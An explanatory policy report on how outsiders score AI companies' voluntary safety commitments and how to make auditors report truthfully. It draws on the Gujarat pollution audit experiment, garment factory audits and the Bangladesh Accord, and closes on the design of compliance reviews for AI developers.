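Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they did not find sufficient public evidence that it had kept a commitment. A zero doesn't mean that the company broke the commitment, because a company that kept its promise but published nothing about it would also score zero. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything about what they did.

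A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise are likely to publish evidence of it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of keeping a promise, and would never publish evidence of keeping it if it hadn't. A bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws, is useless if outsiders haven't heard of it, so perhaps 95% of companies that run one announce it. A zero then lowers the chance that the company has one from 50% to about 5%. Perhaps only 40% of companies with an insider threat programme would describe it in public, so a zero on that question lowers the chance only to about 38%.

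The low score for model weights is therefore less alarming than it first seems, while the low score for bug bounties is more alarming. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company's public documents satisfied each of the three questions on weights, so other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves. For example, a company can say that it restricts access to weights without explaining how.

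A company can also score zero on a question because of how the scorers split a promise. The White House text lets companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems or include those systems in an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate questions, so a company that did only one got half marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta all scored 50% for this reason, though on a plain reading each had done what it promised. If either option had earned full marks, the average for that commitment would have been 50% rather than 34%.

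Other duties barely apply to some of the companies that signed them. Eight companies had no flagship model that made sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them four points for marking such content. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from duties that did not apply to it. Without those duties, its score falls from 47% to 30%. Scale AI, scored on its military and intelligence planning product Donovan, got the four automatic points for sound and images but zeros for protecting model weights.

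Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should tailor commitments to what each company does. Their example is the White House's 2024 pledge against image-based sexual abuse, which set different duties for Meta and Microsoft according to the services they run. Until governments do that, a scorer would do better to mark duties that don't fit a company's work "not applicable" and leave them out of its total.

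### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to score from outside because its main promise was to publish a framework. If nobody can find a company's framework, the company has almost certainly not published one.

METR keeps the simplest record, a list of which signatories have published a framework and which have not. It doesn't grade them, and it adds that listing a document is not an endorsement. An early copy of the list puts Nvidia among the companies without a framework, and a later copy includes Nvidia's. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve published frameworks:

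| | Original sixteen signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM (a summary of how it governs AI), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| Had not published one | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

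The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit in February 2025. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had not published one, and it urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

A list like this is hard to dispute, but a careful framework and a hollow one count the same on it. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could drop almost any protection under those terms and still appear on the list.

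The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI development, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. The highest grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which METR lists as having frameworks. The two records are consistent because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project graded whether it contained everything the company had promised.

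Grading the quality of the documents lowers the scores much further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks from 2025 and found that a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a good deal by borrowing from one another.

### The AI Safety Index

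The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies much more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it counted outside evidence such as benchmark results and safety incidents. It also sent the companies a survey about matters they rarely publish, including how they treat whistleblowers and use models internally before release.

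Seven experts on AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and graded each company in each area. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the Institute averaged their grades.

The table sets the grades beside the other records. In the Index's scores, 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | White House score, to December 2024 | Published a safety framework | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade and score, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
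|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | D | F (0.47) | No |
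| Mistral | Did not sign | Not in full | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

These grades mostly measure whether a company's practices are adequate, rather than whether it kept its promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, so they broke no promise by having no framework. Only five of the 37 indicators come under the heading of voluntary commitments. One of those is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised. A company could lose marks on both without breaking a promise.

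The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the table, though Z.ai, which answered, scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba, which didn't. Some of this pattern probably comes from the scoring method, because answering earns credit directly and gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a long survey.

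### Whether the scorers agree

Four of these companies also have a White House score. Both lists put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, Google third and Meta fourth. The Midas Project also gave Anthropic its highest grade. This agreement gives slight support to the order of the companies, though four is a small sample.

The scorers agree much less about how good the companies are. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, which would be a B at most American schools, but the Index gave it a C. They gave credit for meeting what they considered the minimum for public accountability, even when a company's other practices counted against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The Index's reviewers could weigh good and bad practices together.

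The scorers' agreement on the order of the developers is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be, because the scorers all read much the same policies and technical reports.

xAI and Z.ai show how far the choice of method can matter. xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not, so METR's list favours xAI. The Index ranks Z.ai higher overall, mainly, according to the Institute, because Chinese regulation requires some safety work of it. Even in the area of safety frameworks, xAI got only a D, against a D- for Z.ai, which had none.

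Scorers can disagree about plain facts as well. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounty, writing that the company had expanded it to cover problems with its models. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by Transformer in mid-2024, reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, found that the bounty excluded such problems. The programme could have changed later that year, but the OpenAI page that Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. A reader would have to check the programme's terms to find out who was right, which is easier because Wang and colleagues named their source.

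It is harder to tell how closely the Index's seven reviewers agreed, because the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may let them grade more frankly, but it also means readers can't tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who all thought the company mediocre or from a panel split between Bs and Ds. If reviewers' grades typically fell half a point either side of the average, the average would be uncertain by about 0.2 points. The 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then be small, and the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba would be meaningless.

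### Disclosure and conduct

Any score that depends on public documents partly measures how much a company publishes. Wang and colleagues consider this partly fair, because companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. They also score disclosure directly. Seven of their thirty questions are about whether the company published something and only two are about rewards for reporting flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much toward the total. If all eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google.

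Scores based on public evidence can follow the criteria and still mislead someone who takes them as a measure of which company tested its models harder. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it scored zero on all three red-teaming questions because its documents didn't show that the internal exercises covered the required risks or that the external ones were properly organised. Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Salesforce may well have done more testing than Stability AI but described it less usefully.

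More seriously, the rule against outside evidence means that almost nothing can count against a company. Transformer relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based mainly on its published report on o1, a later model. Even if they had been scoring GPT-4o, the rule would have excluded the whistleblower's account. The rule also excludes false rumours and treats companies equally, but companies seldom publish evidence of their own breaches.

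Admitting outside evidence helps only if the evidence is public before the cutoff. In July 2026 the Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the reviewers could not have known about the warnings that OpenAI staff had reportedly given before the break-in. They gave OpenAI only a C+, but a reader might easily have taken first place as a sign that its testing was under control.

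### Who does the scoring, and whether companies can reply

Groups that score from public evidence don't depend on companies for business, as paid auditors do, but they have interests of their own. The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter safety practices, and bad grades help their campaigns more than good ones. When the Index came out, the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Some of the reviewers also run campaigning organisations. A panel like this has little reason to flatter companies, so its good grades are fairly strong evidence. The reasons behind its bad grades are worth checking, because those grades are weaker evidence.

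METR works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so it would risk those relationships by publishing harsh grades. Its list avoids this risk because it contains no grades.

Academic authors are probably the most detached. Wang and colleagues disclose that a Stanford fellowship supports one of them and that another finished the work before taking a job in government. Transformer's article ends with a disclosure that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind. Such disclosures take little effort and are useful because readers can allow for an interest they know about.

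A scorer can also make honest mistakes, which companies are well placed to spot. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe doesn't include showing companies their draft scores. That protects the scorers from lobbying, but it also means companies can't point out missed documents before the scores are final. The researchers admit that companies often take documents down or place them several layers deep in a website. A company could send in a missing page afterwards, but the December 2024 cut-off would exclude anything it wrote in response.

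For a 2024 MIT Technology Review article, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä directly asked the seven original signatories how they had met each White House commitment, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with hers. The Future of Life Institute uses both public evidence and company responses. It surveys companies before scoring them and provides an address for corrections afterwards.

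Developers' replies are useful but need checking. In its own account of its progress, Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because the commitment was to share more than was already public. When Transformer asked Meta why it didn't appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, which the White House text mentions, Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. The reply confirms that Meta was not running the self-copying test, and it gives readers a specific alternative to judge, which a zero in a table would not.

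### Whether scores change what companies do

Scorers generally hope that companies will improve to avoid a bad grade, but there is little evidence that this happens. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index, which has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that they could use in several ways. That benefit depends on what campaigners do with the scores, and the finding doesn't show that companies behave better because they are graded.

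The evidence that public scoring changes AI developers' behaviour is mixed. Nvidia published a framework after METR had listed it as missing, but six other signatories on the same list did not. Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell, and three stayed the same. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are at least as likely to explain that as its D in the previous edition. According to Axios, the Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. If bad grades were a strong deterrent, the companies graded most often should have been more reluctant to do that.

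Scores can change what companies write more easily than what they do. Nvidia and Salesforce could each gain a point under Wang and colleagues' method by publishing one sentence saying that they use insider threat detection on their own AI systems. A true statement would give readers useful information with almost no effort from the company. But the score would rise even if the statement were false, and the error would last until an employee, a journalist or an auditor with access to the systems found it.

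## What makes an outside auditor report truthfully

An auditor with access to a company's operations can catch a false statement that outsiders would miss, but may have a reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose a bakery chain hires an inspector to certify that its eighty shops give away their unsold bread. If the inspector reports that twelve of them throw it away, the chain can hire someone else next year, and other chains may hear that this inspector is difficult. An inspector who needs the work will be tempted to report the twelve violations as misunderstandings.

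This conflict of interest is nearly universal. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every market they knew of. They report a randomised experiment in which someone else hired the auditor.

### The old audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. An audit team visited three times a year, for about a day each time. It measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

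The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it could close a polluting plant or have its electricity cut off.

Few people trusted the audits. A proper one cost about 40,000 rupees (then around $800) at a typical textile plant, but plants paid an average of 24,000, and some people said they could get a report for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Because the regulator wasn't following up on the audits, industry then went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

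### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
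2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

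Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that anyone would check. The results below combine all the pollutants.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

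The new system cut false passes by about 80%. If the repeat readings were accurate and auditors rarely failed a clean plant, auditors under the old system passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed, and auditors under the new one passed about one in seven. These rates are similar to those of the lenient and strict checkers in the earlier example.

Part of the gap under the old system could have arisen even if auditors reported truthfully, because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, and could have run their filters properly on audit days. But this can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system, since plants in both groups knew their audit dates.

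The pattern of the readings also suggests that auditors were making numbers up. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The colleges found more very clean plants as well as more dirty ones. An auditor who wanted to flatter a clean plant would have reported its low reading, so it is more likely that auditors saved money by writing down a narrow pass without measuring anything.

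The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, so its effect did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm across the two years and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants in the new system.

### What happened to the pollution

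About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the difference, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

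The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but mostly stayed over the limit. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The finding about auditors is more useful for voluntary commitments than the finding about pollution, because auditors responded to who hired, paid and checked them, and those arrangements can exist without any law. But the plants were responding to a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

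### Why nobody can say which change worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately and expected some to fail alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency wins business, even with some repeat checks. Random assignment removes that reward, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will still be tempted to skip it.

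The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. A company that adopts only random assignment therefore can't assume it will get any of the benefit.

There is limited evidence on how each part of the new system affected reporting. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling for a year. This was probably because auditors became more careful, but the change in pay was not randomised, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the rise. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a surprise check on one of their plants.

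The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, issued in August (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the project's developer assigns. If that clause lets developers choose their auditors, the old conflict of interest will remain.

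### What 16,795 factory audits suggest

Clothing and toy brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and send auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. All the data came from one large auditing company.

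The study compared audits of the same factory, which controls for lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry. The average audit found about 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
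| The team was all women rather than all men | 0.35 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Teams also found more violations when their longest-serving member had more years at the company, although each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Skills learned on the job, such as how to spot a doctored payroll, seem to matter more than general education.

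This study is observational, because nobody assigned auditors or payment arrangements at random. The auditing company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, and the brands nearly always decided who would pay, so factories had little chance to pick a lenient auditor. Short and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could still explain the results, and they call for randomised experiments.

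This study also lacks the repeat measurements that made the Gujarat results persuasive, so a team that reports more violations may be more honest, more skilled or fussier. The number of violations reported varied with who paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat findings, but the difference was small. That may be because the auditing company had a reputation to protect with the brands, or because auditors who wanted to please the factory did so even when the brand paid.

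The evidence for rotating auditors is also modest. Returning auditors reported about 4% fewer violations, perhaps because they had become friends with the managers or looked in the same places as last time. But Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though the state had a three-year limit on audit firms. A new auditor can notice what the last one missed, but still depends on the client for work.

### Rana Plaza

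Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013. Bennett Jones' *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action* reports that 1,130 people died and 2,520 were injured. Auditors had visited factories in the building in the two years before the collapse.

An affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland carried out one audit in June 2012. In 2016 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal campaign group, and others complained about it to the office in Germany's economics ministry that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office issued its final statement in June 2018. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) emphasises that the office ruled out the company's joint responsibility for the disaster, and describes the work as a social audit (a check on working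 conditions) of one floor. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018) instead emphasises the recommendation that the industry discuss whether audit reports should be more open and whether factory owners should pay for them.

The other audits more clearly show the problem of limited scope. The Canadian retailer Loblaw hired the French company Bureau Veritas to audit suppliers in the building in 2011 and 2012. According to BHR Law's *Das v George Weston*, Loblaw chose a "basic social audit" both times, which did not cover the building's structure or whether it met building codes. Victims and their families sued in Ontario, but the courts dismissed the case. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* reports the appeal ruling that the auditor owed the victims no duty regarding the building's structure because it had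 never undertaken to inspect it.

The retailer had hired Bureau Veritas, so the auditor did not depend on the factories for the job. But even an honest auditor with no reason to please a factory could have answered every question on the form correctly without considering whether the building would stand up. Better incentives would not have fixed that, because the retailer had ordered an audit that did not cover structural safety.

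A wider audit can also fail. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a well-regarded standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, both of which the standard prohibited.

### The Accord

In May 2013, weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required brands to sign, but the terms were legally binding on those that did. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord* lists the Accord's principles, which include independent oversight and prices high enough to pay for safe workplaces. Brands also had to stop buying from factories that refused to operate safely.

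The Accord had its own chief safety inspector, and its inspections covered the buildings' structure as well as fire and electrical safety. By mid-2014 it had completed more than 800 and begun publishing the reports, along with each factory's plan for repairs, according to ISHN's *Progress report Bangladesh Accord has completed 800 inspections* (2014). A worker could therefore look up what the factory was supposed to fix and see whether it had. In 2020 the work passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, a body that the Bangladeshi industry, brands and unions run together. ("RMG" stands for ready-made garments.)

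On 30 June 2026 the programme covered 1,773 factories. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 safety problems since the inspections began. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81% of them. The figure is 88% if it includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors hadn't yet checked.

It is good practice to count the repairs factories report separately from those inspectors have confirmed. Factories reported that 73% of boiler problems were fixed or ready for checking, but inspectors had confirmed only 13%. The factories may well have been telling the truth, because regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. The separate count lets readers see that most of the 73% rested on the factories' word alone.

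Older figures are hard to compare with these because the Accord's steering committee changed the method of calculation from January 2026. In January 2023 the correction rate for problems from the first inspections was 91%, according to The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* (2023). By June 2026 the confirmed rate for those problems was 81%, but the drop does not necessarily mean that factories had undone their repairs.

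Averages can also make factories sound safer than they are. In late 2017 overall progress was 80%, but only 120 of more than 1,600 factories had fixed everything from their first inspection, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. More than a decade after the Rana Plaza collapse, The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* put the number at 665 out of 1,800. A factory may have made progress by replacing its wiring, but without a working fire alarm its workers may not hear about a fire in time.

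These are large numbers of repairs, and many would probably not have happened under the old audits. But nobody assigned factories to the Accord at random, and it changed the inspectors, scope, publicity and consequences at once, so its record isn't enough to determine which change mattered most.

### What an honest auditor can still miss

Factories often get several weeks' notice of an audit, which is enough time to unblock a fire exit or send child workers home. Yet Short and colleagues found surprisingly little difference when visits were unannounced. Many of the violations, such as too few emergency exits, may have been impossible to hide even with notice. Their result doesn't rule out a real benefit, and surprise should matter more for things that people can change quickly, as the workers in Bernstein's phone factory did when they put on both gloves for a customer.

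Managers can prepare records for an audit as easily as they can prepare a factory floor. They can keep one set of timesheets for the auditor and another for payroll, and both may look in order. Auditors can compare timesheets with production figures or interview workers away from their supervisors, but they need to know to do this.

Workers know about some breaches that a visiting auditor can't see. An auditor can check that a door opens today, but not whether someone locked it last night, and a supervisor who threatens people for refusing overtime is unlikely to do so in front of a visitor. The International Accord, which continues the original agreement, lets workers complain confidentially, tells everyone in the factory what investigators found, and publishes a summary without the complainant's name. In late 2025 it widened its complaints channel in Bangladesh to cover issues beyond health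 and safety.

Repeat checks need something two people can measure separately. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later, but an auditor's judgement that a company takes insider threats seriously is much harder to repeat. If a second auditor disagrees, nobody can be sure which one was wrong. A commitment that specifies a test, a sample and a pass mark is much easier to check twice.

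### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The Gujarat package has by far the best support, but only if an organisation adopts all four parts. Dropping the repeat checks to save money would be especially unwise, because readers also learn from them how often the auditors pass something that should fail. Most published audits don't report that rate.

Weaker, observational evidence supports having the customer pay rather than the supplier, sending someone who has not audited the site before, and training auditors to recognise the particular tricks they will meet. These steps are cheap enough to be worth taking anyway. Gujarat required formal qualifications, limited repeat engagements and threatened to disqualify dishonest auditors, yet its auditors still passed most of the readings that should have failed. These measures therefore offer little assurance without something stronger.

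The case for publishing each site's findings, making terms legally binding and providing a confidential complaints channel rests mostly on good arguments, as does the case for unannounced audits, at least on the factory data. Rana Plaza is an equally good reason to base an audit's scope on what could kill people rather than on what the standard form covers. But no experiment has tested these features the way Duflo and colleagues tested the ones they studied.

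Someone also has to run the system. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and the regulator wrote to the plants about the new rules. Companies with voluntary pledges have no regulator to do this, but they could set up a shared body and give up the right to choose their own auditors. The brands that signed the Accord agreed to something close to that, but only after more than a thousand people had died.

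## Outside reviews of AI developers with access to internal information

Unlike the clothing brands that signed the Accord, AI developers still choose their own outside reviewers. Since 2025, some developers have let these reviewers read internal documents, question staff and use models that aren't available to the public. Readers can learn different things from the resulting reports, depending first on what the company asked the reviewer to find out.

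Suppose a bakery advertises its bread as safe for people with nut allergies and has a policy of washing its mixers between batches. One inspector could check whether the staff follow the policy. Another could assess whether the bakery has good reasons for believing that washing removes all traces of nuts.

An outside reviewer can check whether a company follows its stated procedures, which is a compliance review, or whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion that a danger is small, which might be called a risk review.

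METR's published reviews of Anthropic are almost entirely risk reviews. Anthropic writes a report arguing that some risk from its models is low, and METR assesses the argument. METR's agreement with the argument doesn't establish that Anthropic kept its promises. According to Homewood and colleagues, by 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their safety frameworks. METR's risk reviews shouldn't count toward Anthropic's commitment, because they assess risk rather than compliance.

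### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues break the design of a compliance review into six choices and suggest a cheap and a thorough version of each, with a compromise in between. (The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.)

| Choice | Cheapest version | Most thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with specialists |
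| What they may use | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Those, plus internal records, staff interviews and technical systems |
| How they assess | Grade the framework's own wording | Test a full set of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | A public summary, with detailed results for key outsiders |
| What a bad result delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in key areas |
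| When it happens | When the company decides | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues favour pairing an accounting firm with specialists because no type of firm is good at every part of a review. Accounting firms are used to handling confidential information, while organisations such as METR have little experience of compliance reviews. Security auditors can test a company's defences but may be less able to assess how it makes decisions. A drawback of mixed teams is some confusion about who is responsible for the verdict.

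Law firms are skilled at interviewing people, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. Homewood and colleagues list this confidentiality as an advantage. It is one for the company, but may be a disadvantage for members of the public who want to know what the lawyers found.

The most revealing sources change when people know a reviewer is reading them. For example, staff who learn that a reviewer will see their messages may take awkward conversations elsewhere. A reviewer can partly make up for this by sitting in on meetings or following a piece of work from start to finish.

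To assess compliance, the reviewer can grade each clause of the framework as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can turn the clauses into controls for the reviewer to test. A less common approach is to grade how well developed each process is on a five-step scale. For a promise to forecast dangerous abilities, the bottom step would be little or no forecasting, the middle one a documented process that staff follow consistently, and the top one an excellent forecasting record that a reviewer can recalculate. Companies often aim for the middle step. The scale suits work that staff can do well or badly, but a company with a well-developed process can still skip it when it matters.

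The nuclear industry offers a cautious precedent for disclosure. Its operators' association reviews power plants and keeps the results confidential, but a plant may announce that a review happened. Homewood and colleagues suggest that if a company publishes a summary of a review, the reviewer could write it, as often happens in finance. This seems well worth insisting on, because a company could summarise a mixed review accurately and still leave out what readers most need.

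Even the thorough version doesn't stop everything until the company complies in full. That is sensible, because if one late form could hold up a release, the reviewer would be under strong pressure to overlook late forms. But someone has to decide which areas are key before the results arrive, and someone needs the power to act on those results. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets up points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto big advances in capability. A bad compliance review would help inform those decisions.

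A company that chooses the date of its review can invite the reviewer in when everything is in good order. A fixed annual date prevents that, though the findings can go out of date as quickly as those of an internal audit. A review after a major release or a serious incident would come when the findings matter most.

### From a clause to a test

One of Homewood and colleagues' example objectives is that a model's safety case should stay accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They list five controls that could support the objective, including a meeting to re-examine the safety case after each release.

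To test that control, a reviewer could take the past year's releases from the engineers' release log. A list from the safety team would be worse evidence, because a team that forgot to hold a meeting may also have left that release off its list. For each release, the reviewer asks when the meeting took place, who attended and what they decided. If the company made eight releases and has records of six meetings, the control failed twice. The reviewer can report this without judging how dangerous the models are.

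Writing the test also shows that the control sets no deadline for holding the meeting after a release, so a meeting eleven months later would count. The company would need to add a deadline, say 14 days.

Even then, the control could pass without achieving its objective. Eight meetings could all have taken place on time and each concluded in five minutes that nothing had changed. For a harder test, a reviewer could take something staff learned after a release, such as a new way round the model's filters, and check whether anyone revised the safety case. The reviewer would need to recognise which discoveries should have led to a revision, so an accounting firm working alone might struggle.

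Some clauses can't be tested. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company could satisfy this clause without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with a promise to respond in a stated way when a stated condition is met. For instance, the company might promise to consult an outside expert whenever two of its own tests disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without such a change, the correct verdict on the clause is "cannot be determined", and a reviewer who counts it as a pass overstates the company's compliance.

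### What a review costs

One drawback is the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count appears to cover all kinds of third parties, so reviewers probably caused few of the incidents. A company can log every file the reviewer opens and divide sensitive material among several people, but both precautions slow the review.

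Reviews also take money and staff time. Senior managers negotiate the terms, lawyers check documents before they are shared, and engineers sit for interviews. Some of this work takes about the same effort however narrow the review is, so it burdens small developers most. A company can save time by reviewing itself first and fixing the problems it finds, which is worthwhile if the fixes last after the outside review ends.

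Employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain from a release that a bad finding could delay. Legal risk can also discourage them, since a document showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Interviewing staff privately and telling them in writing what their confidentiality agreements let them say both help with the fear of retaliation, but do little about the financial incentive to stay quiet.

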